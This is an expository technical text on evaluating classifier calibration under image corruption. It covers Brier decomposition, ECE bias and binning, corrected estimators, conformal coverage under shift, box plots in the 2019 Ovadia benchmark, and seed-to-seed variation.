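The model that ignores the picture has the best ECE but the worst Brier score and log-likelihood. For the other model, the Brier score rises by 0.609 between the clean images and severity 5. Lost resolution accounts for 0.540 of the rise and worse calibration for only 0.069. Even if the model had lowered its confidence to 55%, its Brier score would have risen to 0.675. A rising Brier score is therefore not evidence of worsening calibration, so anyone measuring calibration should report the reliability term separately.

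If a model becomes more overconfident without changing its answers, the reliability term gets worse. If blur makes cats and dogs look alike, resolution falls, and adjusting the confidence can't restore it. A change in the mix of classes would alter the uncertainty term. Overconfidence can also outweigh the information a model gets from the picture. In this example, a model with 30% accuracy and 80% confidence would have a Brier score of 1.13, worse than the model that ignores the picture.

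Temperature scaling can change only the reliability term. It keeps different sets of probabilities different, so the groups and the resolution stay the same. Averaging several networks produces new groups and often new answers, so an ensemble can also change resolution.

Calibration error can also be understood as the improvement in a proper score from replacing each predicted probability with the actual frequency. In the example, correcting the predicted 80% to the actual 55% at severity 5 lowers the Brier score from 0.744 to 0.675, and the difference is the reliability term. The same correction lowers the negative log-likelihood from 1.84 to 1.68, so its calibration part is 0.16.

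*Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (Gruber and Buettner, 2022) relates calibration errors to proper scores that bound them from above and are easier to estimate. For example, the Brier score can never be smaller than its reliability term. The bound may be loose, as it is at severity 5 in the table, where the Brier score is 0.744 and the reliability term is 0.069. But temperature scaling leaves resolution unchanged, so any change it makes to the Brier score exactly equals the change in calibration error, and a tester can measure it without bins.

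### Why a calibrated model gets a positive ECE

Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated, and one bin holds *m* answers that each have a probability *p* of being right. By chance, the share of right answers will be a little above or below *p*. The typical size of this error, its standard deviation, is √(p(1 − p)/m). For large *m*, the error follows a bell curve, and the average absolute value of such an error is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard deviation. ECE adds up absolute values, so an error above *p* in one bin doesn't cancel an error below it in another. With *n* answers in M bins of equal size, *m* is n/M, and the expected ECE is about

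0.80 × √(p(1 − p) × M / n).

With 10,000 test images split evenly into 15 bins, each bin holds about 667 answers. For a perfectly calibrated model with all confidences near 0.95, the standard deviation of each bin's accuracy is 0.0084 and the expected ECE is about 0.007. If the confidences are near 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.0194 and the expected ECE is about 0.015. So if a model's confidence and accuracy fall together from 95% to 50%, its expected ECE roughly doubles along the sweep even though it stays perfectly calibrated.

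This floor depends on the size of the test set. With ImageNet-C's 50,000 images per condition, it is about 0.003 at high confidence and 0.007 at 50% confidence. With 1,000 images, it rises to 0.021 and 0.049, so a small test set can make a well-calibrated model look seriously miscalibrated.

The floor inflates ECE less when the true error is larger. If the true gap in every bin is much larger than the noise, the measured gap almost always has the right sign, and chance errors in both directions nearly cancel. With 10,000 images, this bias is negligible for the example's ECEs of 0.02 on clean images and 0.25 at severity 5. A true gap of 0.01 at 50% confidence, however, would be measured as about 0.017 on average. The bias can therefore distort comparisons between two well-calibrated methods, but it can't explain a rise from 0.02 to 0.25.

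The calculation assumes bins with equal numbers of answers. Many papers instead use bins of equal width, such as 0 to 1/15 and 1/15 to 2/15, which can make the floor change more. If all 10,000 clean answers have confidences near 95%, they fall into one bin and the floor is only about 0.002. If corruption spreads the confidences evenly from 0 to 1, all 15 bins are used and the floor rises to about 0.012, a sevenfold increase.

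Roelofs, Cain and colleagues confirmed the problem by simulation in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020). They fitted a curve to the confidences of a real CIFAR-10 network, drew artificial confidences from it, and marked each answer right with a probability equal to its confidence. The simulated model was therefore perfectly calibrated, yet the usual 15-bin calculation systematically gave large errors across a million simulated test sets of 200 answers each. A tester can estimate the floor for any condition in a sweep by keeping the model's actual confidences, simulating which answers are right in the same way, and averaging the ECE over many repetitions.

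Bins can also make calibration look better than it is. Suppose one bin covers confidences from 60% to 80%. Half of its answers have 62% confidence and are right 72% of the time, and the other half have 78% confidence and are right 68% of the time. Average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the bin shows no gap, although the confidence in each half is off by 10 points. Kumar and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, the binned error is never larger than the true error. They also construct cases where the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49.

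Their experiment on ImageNet suggests that this matters in practice. They adjusted the confidence of a network with 64.3% accuracy and measured its calibration on 25,000 images. With 15 bins the error was about 0.02, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice as large. (They used the root mean square of the gaps, which gives large gaps more weight than ordinary ECE does.) Using more bins hides less error, but each bin holds fewer answers, which raises the noise floor. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins depends on the sample size, the distribution of confidences and the true calibration, so no single number is best for every condition.

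### Corrections and confidence intervals

The noise is easiest to correct when the gaps are squared. In a bin with *m* answers and true accuracy *a*, the expected squared gap is the true squared gap plus a(1 − a)/m. Kumar and colleagues analyse an estimator from weather forecasting that subtracts an estimate of this excess:

Σ (|B_m| / n) × [(conf(B_m) − acc(B_m))² − acc(B_m)(1 − acc(B_m)) / (|B_m| − 1)].

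Without the correction, the bias is up to about 1/n per bin, or B/n across B bins. Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed for a given relative precision grows in proportion to B without the correction, but only to √B with it. Their proof applies to models that output a limited number of different probabilities. For other models, the correction removes noise but can't recover the errors that cancel inside a bin. When the true error is small, the corrected estimate can be negative, and testers then usually report zero.

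An uncorrected score can rank models in the wrong order. *T-Cal* (2022), a paper on testing whether a model is calibrated, gives an example in which a miscalibrated model has a lower uncorrected squared error, on average, than a calibrated one. This can happen because the noise in a bin shrinks as its true accuracy moves away from 50%, and that reduction can exceed a small real gap.

Roelofs and colleagues compared several estimators on simulated data modelled on ten real combinations of network and dataset. For every binned estimator, bins with equal numbers of answers gave less bias than bins of equal width. Their method for choosing the number of bins starts with two and adds more as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next higher one. On realistic data, this method's average absolute bias was about 30% lower than that of the corrected estimator from weather forecasting, but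 the corrected estimator did better for perfectly calibrated models.

In their tests, the choice of estimator affected which method was selected for adjusting the confidence. For each of the ten combinations, they used a calibration score to choose among three methods. Selecting by the usual ECE gave the best method according to their fitted curves in 3 of the 10 cases, and selecting by their own estimator did so in 7.

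The method from Roelofs and colleagues has a weakness in corruption tests because it assumes that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. They justify this assumption for test data that resemble the training data, but corruption could break it. For instance, a certain kind of noise might make a network give many different objects the same label with high confidence. The method would then stop adding bins early and might underestimate the calibration error.

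In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) avoid the upward bias by using different data to find the gaps and to measure them. They split the test set into five parts and use four to fit a function that estimates whether the model is over- or underconfident at each level of confidence. In the fifth part, they score each right answer as 1 and each wrong one as 0. They take the confidence minus the score where the function indicates overconfidence, and the score minus the confidence where it indicates underconfidence. They then average these differences, repeating the process so that each part is held out once. Where the function has the direction right, the expected difference equals the true gap, and where it has the direction wrong, the expected difference is negative. The expected result is therefore never higher than the true error, before negative totals are set to zero.

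Berta and colleagues tested this on 176 two-class classifiers for tabular data, using simulated labels so that the true calibration error was known. The median true error was only 0.012. Most methods that use the same data to find and measure the gaps overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of the simulated tests, while the versions that use separate data did so in 13% to 34%. The new estimator tended to underestimate the error, with a median estimate of 84% of the true value. Ordinary ECE with equal-sized bins was about as accurate overall, and estimators that use the same data twice were better at ranking models. Berta and colleagues also prove that no estimator can be unbiased in general, even in the simplest setting. None of their tests involved corrupted images, so it is uncertain how well the results carry over to a severity sweep.

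A corrected estimate still varies by chance, so it needs a confidence interval. A common method is the bootstrap, which draws many new test sets at random from the original, with replacement, and measures how much the score varies across them. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, show that bootstrap intervals contain the true calibration error less often than they should, especially when that error is small. In a sweep, this problem is usually worst for clean data and the mildest corruptions.

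The estimate behaves differently for calibrated and miscalibrated models, and the tester doesn't know in advance which kind a model is. Sun and colleagues derive an interval for the squared error that allows for both cases. It includes zero when the estimate is too small to distinguish the model from a calibrated one. On simulated data, their intervals were valid and shorter than those from other general-purpose methods. Such intervals account only for the randomness in choosing test examples, not for differences between runs or corruption types.

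Small calibration errors also take a lot of data to detect. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, reliably detecting an error of 2 percentage points took more than 10,000 examples. With fewer than 500 examples, the error had to exceed 10 points.

### Coverage of prediction sets

Another way to test a model's probabilities is to let it give a set of answers and check how often the set contains the right one. Conformal prediction builds these sets to contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The share of sets that do is called coverage. Coverage is a proportion, so it needs no confidence bins and has no noise floor like ECE's.

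In a common version, the tester runs the model on 999 labelled images that it was not trained on and gives each a score of 1 minus the model's probability for the correct class. The 900th smallest score becomes the threshold. If the threshold is 0.95, the set for a new image contains every class with a probability of at least 5%. The photograph with 80% for cat, 16% for fox and 4% for dog would get the set "cat, fox".

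If the new images come from the same source as the 999, the sets contain the right answer at least 90% of the time on average, however poor the model is. This guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the order of the images carries no information. Corrupting only the new images breaks exchangeability, so the guarantee no longer holds. We can then measure coverage at each severity and compare it with the 90% target.

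Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Predicted Class Correction*, set their thresholds on clean ImageNet images and measured coverage on all 15 corruption types of ImageNet-C at severities 3 and 5. The table orders the types by coverage at severity 5. The figures are rounded averages over three random splits of the data, not over runs. The last column is the remainder, the share of images whose prediction set contained only wrong answers.

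| Corruption type | Coverage, severity 3 | Coverage, severity 5 | Empty sets, severity 5 | Only wrong answers, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 84% | 75% | 10% | 15% |
| JPEG compression | 77% | 52% | 18% | 29% |
| Pixelation | 69% | 37% | 26% | 37% |
| Zoom blur | 53% | 37% | 27% | 36% |
| Fog | 63% | 36% | 26% | 38% |
| Frost | 44% | 33% | 31% | 36% |
| Elastic stretching | 71% | 26% | 16% | 57% |
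| Snow | 49% | 26% | 35% | 39% |
| Defocus blur | 50% | 23% | 50% | 27% |
| Motion blur | 51% | 22% | 43% | 36% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 28% | 14% | 50% | 36% |
| Impulse noise | 50% | 11% | 52% | 36% |
| Shot noise | 47% | 11% | 49% | 40% |
| Gaussian noise | 51% | 10% | 55% | 36% |
| Contrast | 60% | 5% | 76% | 19% |

No condition reaches the 90% target. Averaged over the 15 corruption types, coverage is 56% at severity 3 and 28% at severity 5, but at severity 5 it ranges from 75% for brightness to 5% for contrast. The ranking of the types also changes with severity. Contrast has the sixth-highest coverage at severity 3 and the lowest at severity 5, so testing it at only one of these levels would be misleading.

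A set is empty when no class reaches the threshold, which means the model's probability is spread thinly over many classes. Octadion and colleagues call this abstaining. An empty set at least warns the user, unlike a set with only wrong answers. Elastic stretching is the most dangerous type in the table when judged by how often images get only wrong answers. Its coverage is about the same as snow's, but this happens for 57% of its images, compared with 39% for snow. Contrast has the worst coverage, but only 19% of its images get such sets because most of its failures are empty sets.

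A coverage curve measures whether a threshold chosen on clean images still works on corrupted ones. This matters to anyone who plans to use the prediction sets, but it doesn't measure whether 80% confidence means 80% accuracy. A model can therefore have low coverage and still be well calibrated. For example, the earlier model that gives each of ten classes 10% has perfectly calibrated probabilities, but if the threshold from clean data requires at least 15%, all of its sets are empty and its coverage is zero.

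High coverage can be just as uninformative, since a set that lists every class always contains the right one. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026), one method reached almost 100% coverage on altered handwritten digits, against a target of 80%, but its sets contained 8.2 of the ten digits on average. A report of coverage therefore has to include the size of the sets.

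Siahkali and colleagues also measured how large the sets have to be to keep their coverage as the images get worse. They changed the appearance of CIFAR-10 images and added Gaussian noise of increasing strength, again with a target coverage of 80%. They set one threshold on clean images and another on labelled images with the same damage as the test images. They averaged the results over five runs.

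| Noise strength | Coverage, clean threshold | Set size, clean threshold | Coverage, refitted threshold | Set size, refitted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 76% | 0.91 | 80% | 1.02 |
| 0.9 | 52% | 0.86 | 80% | 2.34 |
| 1.5 | 30% | 0.83 | 80% | 5.06 |

With the clean threshold, coverage falls from 76% to 30% while the average set size hardly changes, so a user who sees only the sets gets little warning of the drop. With the refitted threshold, coverage stays at 80%, but the sets grow from about one class to five out of ten, which reflects the model's greater uncertainty on damaged images. Refitting requires labelled images with the same damage, which a tester has but an operator in the field usually does not. Siahkali and colleagues also tried a method that needs only unlabelled damaged images. At noise strength 0.9, its coverage was 91% with sets of 3.8 classes, although 2.3 would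 have been enough for 80%. At strength 1.5, coverage fell to 78%.

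## What a box plot across corruption types shows

Testing a method on 16 corruption types at increasing severity produces 16 accuracy curves and 16 ECE curves. Seven methods produce 112 of each, too many for one chart. Ovadia and colleagues used box plots instead, with one box for each method at each severity, and later studies copied the format. The boxes show how much results vary across corruption types. They are easy to mistake for error bars, which show how much a result might vary if someone repeated the experiment.

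### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia and colleagues asked whether methods that give good probabilities on ordinary test data still do so on shifted data. They compared a plain network, labeled "vanilla" in their charts, with six alternatives: temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles of ten networks, stochastic variational inference (SVI), and two methods that save computation by applying dropout or SVI only to the network's final layer. SVI learns a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value, then averages the predictions of many networks drawn from those ranges.

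| Data | Network | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | LeNet, a small image network | Rotation and sideways movement |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 16 corruption types at five severities |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 16 corruption types at five severities |
| Criteo advertisement clicks | Network with three hidden layers | Random replacement of categorical entries |
| 20 Newsgroups posts | LSTM, a network for text | Posts from newsgroups left out of training |

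Each set of photographs has 80 corrupted conditions. The researchers tuned every method's settings by automatic search on all datasets except ImageNet, keeping the settings with the best log-likelihood on clean held-out data. None of the methods were trained on corrupted images.

Accuracy and calibration worsened for every method as corruption became more severe. On the photographs, the methods had similarly low ECE under mild corruption. Under strong corruption, ensembles had the highest accuracy and the lowest ECE. Ensembles also did best on the newsgroup posts and in an extra test on bacterial DNA.

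Temperature scaling kept ECE low on clean and mildly corrupted images, but ECE rose steeply under more severe corruption. This is probably because overconfidence grows with corruption while the temperature stays the same.

An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many weights as one network, so its advantage might come from size alone. To test this, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the plain and dropout networks for CIFAR-10. The larger networks were no more accurate and no better calibrated under medium or strong corruption. This test is only partial, because doubling the filters gives roughly four times as many weights, not ten times. The researchers also tried ensembles of up to 50 networks and found that five networks gave most of the benefit.

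The ranking of methods was similar on most of the datasets but not on MNIST, where SVI had the lowest accuracy on clean digits but the best Brier score under strong shift. A researcher who tested only on MNIST would have picked SVI, which the team could not get to work well on ImageNet or Criteo.

### Sixteen numbers in each box

In the image charts of Ovadia and colleagues, each box summarises a method's 16 results at one severity, one for each corruption type, and the whiskers mark the lowest and highest results. The clean test set has no corruption types, so each method has a single value there. The random choice of test images adds little to the spread. Each condition has 10,000 images on CIFAR-10 and 50,000 on ImageNet, so the standard error of an accuracy is at most half a percentage point.

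Ovadia and colleagues do not state in the paper how many trained models contribute to each box for the image datasets. According to the notes to their published predictions, the CIFAR-10 file has predictions from five independently trained models per method, "for verifying reproducibility", while the ImageNet file has one set of predictions per method. An ImageNet box therefore very probably contains 16 results from one trained model or one ensemble, with no variation between runs.

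The contents of the CIFAR-10 boxes are less clear. Each box could hold 16 results from one of the five models, 16 averages over the five models, or all 80 results. Averaging would smooth out differences between the five models, and pooling would mix those differences with differences between corruption types. Pooling is the least likely of the three because the caption mentions only corruption types.

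By contrast, the shaded bands for the digits show the standard error over ten runs, which is the standard deviation of the runs divided by √10. If the accuracies of the ten runs have a standard deviation of 3 points, the band extends only about 1 point either side of the mean. The band shows how precisely ten runs estimate the average, and it would shrink towards zero with enough runs. Training more models would not shrink a box across corruption types in this way, because some corruptions, such as fog, would still be harder than others, such as brightness.

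### Why the boxes widen

In their blog post on the work of Ovadia and colleagues, Snoek and Nado note that the accuracy boxes grow with severity "as expected". At severity 0, every corruption type is the same clean test set, so there is no spread. Suppose a network gets 90% of clean images right, and each further level lowers its accuracy by 2 points under brightness and 14 points under noise. The two types are 12 points apart at severity 1 (88% and 76%) and 60 points apart at severity 5 (80% and 20%). The spread grows even though the network is stable and was trained once and tested once per condition.

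Real corruption types differ about as much as in this example. In *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization*, Krishnan and Tickoo (2020) reused the published predictions to measure how well a network's uncertainty distinguishes corrupted images from clean ones. Their score is the chance that a random corrupted image gets more spread-out probabilities than a random clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing. For the plain ImageNet network at severity 5, the highest level, the score was 71% for brightness, 93% for Gaussian blur and 99% for contrast. The brightness score means that many brightened images still get probabilities about as concentrated as those for clean images.

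Octadion and colleagues found that coverage also varies more across corruption types at severity 5 than at severity 3. Across the 15 main types of ImageNet-C, the interquartile range of coverage grows from 20 points to 26, and the full range grows from 56 points to 70.

At high enough severity, the boxes would narrow again. Once noise has reduced accuracy to chance level, it can fall no further, while accuracy on the easier corruption types keeps dropping toward that level. If every type destroyed the object, all 16 accuracies on CIFAR-10 would be near 10% and the box would almost vanish. A narrow accuracy box is therefore a good result only if the accuracies are also high.

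On Criteo, SVI's ECE is 0.254 and its Brier score is 0.512 at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, an extreme case in which scrambling the data made no visible difference. About a quarter of the advertisements in this dataset got a click, so a model that predicted "no click" with near certainty for every row would have an ECE of about 0.25 and a Brier score of about 0.5, whatever happened to the inputs. SVI's scores are close to these, which suggests that its results hardly vary because its predictions don't depend on the inputs.

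### Quartiles over all severities

The appendix of the 2019 paper gives quartiles as numbers, but these pool all severities, so they cover 80 conditions on each set of photographs. Criteo has only one kind of corruption, in which entries are replaced with increasing probability, so its quartiles describe the spread across those probabilities. The table shows ECE at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The researchers did not report SVI for ImageNet.

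| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Criteo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.057 / 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.057 / 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.041 / 0.097 / 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 / 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.031 / 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.055 / 0.113 / 0.149 |
| Dropout | 0.021 / 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.017 / 0.043 / 0.109 | 0.043 / 0.085 / 0.116 |
| Ensemble | 0.031 / 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.022 / 0.032 / 0.053 | 0.044 / 0.100 / 0.141 |
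| Last-layer dropout | 0.069 / 0.136 / 0.292 | 0.034 / 0.071 / 0.123 | 0.052 / 0.100 / 0.136 |
| SVI | 0.029 / 0.064 / 0.187 | – | 0.254 / 0.254 / 0.254 |
| Last-layer SVI | 0.058 / 0.135 / 0.275 | 0.065 / 0.106 / 0.148 | 0.066 / 0.127 / 0.162 |

On CIFAR-10, dropout has a slightly better median than the ensemble (0.034 against 0.037) but a much worse 75th percentile (0.174 against 0.110). Someone comparing only medians would pick dropout, which needs just one trained network, and miss how much worse it does in the hardest quarter of the conditions.

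Even the 75th percentile understates what happens at the top of the scale, because severity 5 supplies only 16 of the 80 conditions. Krishnan and Tickoo computed the quartiles at severity 5 alone, again across the 16 corruption types. For CIFAR-10, ECE was as follows:

| Method | 25th percentile | Median | Mean | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.212 | 0.302 | 0.315 | 0.415 |
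| Temperature scaling | 0.100 | 0.183 | 0.199 | 0.292 |
| Dropout | 0.079 | 0.189 | 0.241 | 0.352 |
| Ensemble | 0.055 | 0.105 | 0.161 | 0.255 |

At the strongest corruptions, dropout's median is 0.189, which is higher than its 75th percentile over all severities. Its median is nearly equal to that of temperature scaling, but its mean and 75th percentile are clearly worse. Ovadia and colleagues wrote that dropout "consistently performed better than temperature scaling", which is true of the pooled CIFAR-10 quartiles but not of the strongest corruptions.

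On ImageNet, the ensemble has the lowest ECE at the median and the 75th percentile. Its lead is larger at the 75th, where its ECE is 0.053 and dropout's is 0.109. Dropout has the lowest ECE at the 25th percentile, among the easier conditions. But its probabilities are worse overall than the plain network's, with a median Brier score of 0.754 against 0.733 and a median negative log-likelihood of 3.05 against 2.91. A network that is better calibrated but has a worse Brier score has probably lost resolution.

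Two of the study's written conclusions also don't fully match its tables. On ImageNet, last-layer dropout did slightly better than the plain network at every quartile of ECE, Brier score and log-likelihood, although Ovadia and colleagues write that both last-layer methods did worse on shifted images. Snoek and Nado write in the blog post that temperature scaling often made calibration worse on shifted data, but it lowered ECE at every quartile on both sets of photographs, and on CIFAR-10 it still helped at severity 5. On Criteo, its ECE and Brier score were worse than the plain network's throughout. For photographs, the evidence supports the weaker claim that temperature scaling helps but leaves a large error.

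The ensemble loses its lead on ECE on Criteo, where the plain network and dropout both have lower ECE at all three quartiles. Yet the ensemble has the best negative log-likelihood at all three, with a median of 0.552 against 0.788 for the plain network. It also has the best Brier score at the first two quartiles, but dropout has the better score at the third, 0.393 against 0.395. Several methods have poor Brier scores in absolute terms. Predicting a one-in-four chance of a click for every advertisement would score about 0.38, and the plain network's median is 0.385.

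The CIFAR-10 quartile labels for negative log-likelihood appear to be swapped and need correcting before the tables are reused. The plain network's "25th percentile" is 2.356, its median 1.120 and its "75th percentile" 0.578, and all seven methods show the same order. A 25th percentile cannot exceed the median, and the ImageNet and Criteo rows are in the correct order. With the labels corrected, SVI ranks second in the hard conditions and fourth in the easy ones, so the printed labels would mislead a reader choosing a method for difficult images.

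The other correction concerns the Brier score, which the paper's formula divides by the number of classes. That would cap it at 0.2 for CIFAR-10 and 0.002 for ImageNet. The tables list medians of around 0.4 and 0.7, so the scores there must not include the division.

### What a box leaves out

The boxes don't label individual corruption types, so readers can't see when the type behind the lowest whisker changes, as it may from frosted-glass blur at severity 4 to contrast at severity 5.

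A box also leaves out the shape of the distribution between the quartiles. Suppose two networks have these accuracies on 16 corruption types:

- Network A: 30, 34, 38, 42, 46, 50, 54, 58, 62, 66, 70, 74, 78, 82, 86 and 90%
- Network B: 30, 42, 43, 44, 44, 45, 45, 46, 74, 75, 75, 76, 76, 77, 78 and 90%

If we take the quartiles as the medians of the lower and upper halves, both networks have a minimum of 30%, quartiles of 44% and 76%, a median of 60% and a maximum of 90%, so their box plots are identical. But the corruption types range smoothly in difficulty for network A, while network B handles half of them fairly well and fails on the other half. The type nearest to network B's median is 14 points away from it. It would be useful to know what network B's eight hard types have in common, but the box plot doesn't show that they form a separate group.

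A gap between the mean and the median can show that results are skewed across corruption types. At severity 5 on CIFAR-10, the ensemble's mean ECE is 0.161 and its median is 0.105, so a minority of types with very poor calibration must be raising the mean, though the box plot does not show which types they are.

For comparing methods, the most serious problem is that a box plot doesn't show which results belong to the same corruption type. If one method beats another by 2 points on each of the 16 types, its box is 2 points higher, which is hard to notice when the boxes are 30 points tall. Two methods can also have the same box when one is strong on blur and weak on noise and the other is the reverse. Plotting the 16 results as dots and joining each type's dots across methods would show both patterns, as would calculating the difference between the methods on each type.

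Krishnan and Tickoo's own method is an example of how the choice of summary statistic can change which method looks better. They add a term to the training of SVI that penalises confident mistakes and uncertain correct predictions, and they conclude that the resulting method has lower calibration error than every other method at higher severities. On ImageNet at severity 5, its median ECE is indeed much lower than the ensemble's, at 0.045 against 0.090. On CIFAR-10, its mean is lower, at 0.137 against 0.161, and so are both quartiles, but the ensemble has the lower median, at 0.105 against 0.111. We can't tell from the quartiles how many of the 16 corruption types each method does better on.

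They also reduce each sweep to a single number, the rank correlation between severity and calibration error. It equals 1 if the error rises at every step and is near 0 if the error has no consistent trend. The published values are consistent with a calculation from only six numbers per method, one for each severity from 0 to 5. The score depends only on the order of these numbers, so it ignores how much the error rises. The plain CIFAR-10 network, whose mean ECE goes from 0.046 on clean images to 0.315 at severity 5, gets a 1, but so would a network whose ECE rose at every step from 0.010 to 0.015. The score also ignores the spread across corruption types.

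### Whiskers and notches

Two charts of the same 16 results can look different because authors draw whiskers by different rules. In the 2019 paper, the whiskers reach the minimum and maximum, so each depends on a single corruption type. Adding types to the test can lengthen these whiskers but not shorten them. Other authors stop the whiskers within 1.5 box lengths of the box and plot outliers as separate dots, which don't show which corruption types they are. Some end the whiskers at the 5th and 95th percentiles instead, which trims the extremes when there are thousands of values. With only 16, the 5th percentile falls between the lowest value and the next one, so the whiskers are nearly as long as those that reach the minimum and maximum.

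Some plotting programs can also cut a notch into the sides of the box to show the uncertainty of the median. The notch usually covers

median ± 1.57 × IQR / √n,

where IQR is the interquartile range and *n* the number of values. The constant comes from the bell curve. In a large sample from one, the standard error of the median is about 1.25 standard deviations divided by √n, and the interquartile range is about 1.35 standard deviations. Dividing 1.25 by 1.35 and multiplying by 1.7 gives 1.57. The factor 1.7 is a compromise that makes two notches fail to overlap roughly when their medians differ at the usual 95% level.

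The charts of Ovadia and colleagues have no notches, but we can calculate them for severity 5 on CIFAR-10. There are 16 corruption types, so √n is 4. The ensemble's interquartile range is 0.200, so its notch runs from about 0.03 to 0.18. Dropout's interquartile range is 0.272, and its notch runs from 0.08 to 0.30. The plain network's notch runs from 0.22 to 0.38. By this rule, the ensemble differs from the plain network, but its difference from dropout could be chance.

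That conclusion would be wrong. The formula assumes the two sets of 16 values are unrelated, but both methods were tested on the same corruption types, and a type that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Much of the spread that widens the notches therefore cancels when we compare the methods within each type. The formula also assumes that the 16 types are a random sample from a larger population, which they are not.

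### A chosen list of types

The benchmark's designers picked the corruption types by hand, and several are similar. Google Research's published code for the 2019 study lists 17 types, one more than the paper used. Four are kinds of noise (Gaussian, shot, impulse and speckle) and four are kinds of blur (defocus, frosted glass, Gaussian and zoom), so noise and blur make up at least seven of the paper's 16 types, whichever one was left out. The list includes all four types that Hendrycks and Dietterich set aside for development, but leaves out motion blur and snow, which are among their main 15.

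The omitted types may simply have been unavailable in the software at the time. According to the documentation for the version of the dataset distributed with TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, a later release added corruptions missing from the first.

Such choices can move a box without any change in the model. In the coverage results of Octadion and colleagues at severity 5, the three noise types score 10%, 11% and 11%, and the quartiles across all 15 corruption types are 11% and 37%. If the benchmark had included only shot noise from this group, because the three are so alike, the lower quartile across the remaining 13 types would be 18%, and the box would shrink from 26 points to 19. With 15 types, brightness, at 75%, lies just within 1.5 box lengths of the box, so the whisker extends to it. The shorter box with 13 types would put brightness beyond that limit, and the plot would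 mark it as an outlier.

Adding near-copies of corruption types to a benchmark makes the results look more precise. If a tester added a slightly altered version of each of the 16 types, the quartiles would hardly move, but *n* would double and every notch would shrink by about 30%, even though the test would have gained almost no information. A box across corruption types is best read as a description of one list. It does not estimate how a model would do on corruption in general, because no one has defined the population these types would be sampled from, or how often each occurs in use.

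### Boxes of simulated results

A box plot of ECE against severity can also show something other than differences between corruption types. Gopal (2021), in *Why Calibration Error Is Wrong Given Model Uncertainty*, retested the CIFAR-10 ensembles and dropout models of Ovadia and colleagues and drew charts that look much like theirs, but each box covers a single condition, such as zoom blur at severity 3, and the values inside it are simulated.

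To simulate one ECE value for an ensemble of 50 networks, Gopal picks one network at random, treats it as the truth, and draws a simulated label for every image according to that network's probabilities. Gopal then measures the ECE of the ensemble's averaged probabilities against those labels. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of the ECE that would occur if one of the 50 networks were right. The box spans the 25th to 75th percentiles of this distribution, and the whiskers span the 5th to 95th. A red cross marks the ECE on the real labels. The ensemble passes the check if this real ECE lies between the smallest and largest simulated values.

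A wide box in this chart means the ensemble's networks give different predictions of how well calibrated their average will be. Suppose an ensemble has two networks that always choose the same classes, one with 90% confidence and the other with 50%, so their average confidence is 70%. If the first network's confidence matches its accuracy, 90% of the answers are correct, and if the second's does, 50% are. The ECE is about 0.20 in both cases, so an actual ECE of zero would fail the check because neither network predicts it.

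Gopal concludes that a rising ECE under corruption does not by itself show that an ensemble is unaware of its ignorance, which Ovadia and colleagues had inferred from it. Under zoom blur, the real ECE rose with severity but stayed within the simulated range for the ensemble and for dropout. Under shot noise and Gaussian noise, the models could not account for the error. When Gopal drew each image's label from a different, randomly chosen network, the ensemble passed the ECE check for 16 of 19 corruption types at severity 1 but only two at severity 5. It passed more often when all the labels came from one network, which Gopal considers the correct way to interpret an ensemble.

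The check measures something different from ECE and does not replace it. Someone who uses an ensemble normally sees only the averaged probability. If that is 70% but only half of the answers are right, it misleads them even when the simulation predicted the error. The check is also more lenient toward networks that disagree more, because they produce a wider range. Gopal therefore also reports the width of the range, and prefers the model with the narrower range when two pass. In a test on artificial data from a region left out of the training set, an ensemble and a dropout model both passed, but the dropout model's range was more than three times as wide.

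## How much results vary between training runs

The ImageNet boxes in the 2019 benchmark very probably describe one trained network, or one ensemble, per method. Retraining from new seeds would have changed the 16 values in each box, but the box plot doesn't show how much. The change would have been tiny on clean images, but under some corruptions a second run can differ from the first by several percentage points.

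### Fifty networks from one recipe

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. They tested each network on the clean validation images and on ImageNet-C at severity 5, and reported results for four corruption types.

They also tested 30 copies of BiT ("Big Transfer"), a larger network first trained on a separate, much bigger image collection. All 30 copies started from the same pretrained weights, so they differ only in the last stage of training, on ImageNet. The standard deviations in the table are across runs, in percentage points.

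| Test | ResNet-50, mean accuracy | ResNet-50, standard deviation | BiT, mean accuracy | BiT, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |

If the results follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 ResNet-50 runs differ by about half a point on clean images and about 11 points under pixelation. Under contrast corruption, a typical run differs from the average accuracy of 9.1% by 0.8 points, almost a tenth of that average.

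BiT is far more accurate under all four corruptions, but its runs still vary. They vary most on contrast, where the standard deviation is more than twice that of ResNet-50. Some of this variation may not come from the seed, because the 30 copies used three different rules for setting the starting weights of the new final layer, with ten copies for each rule.

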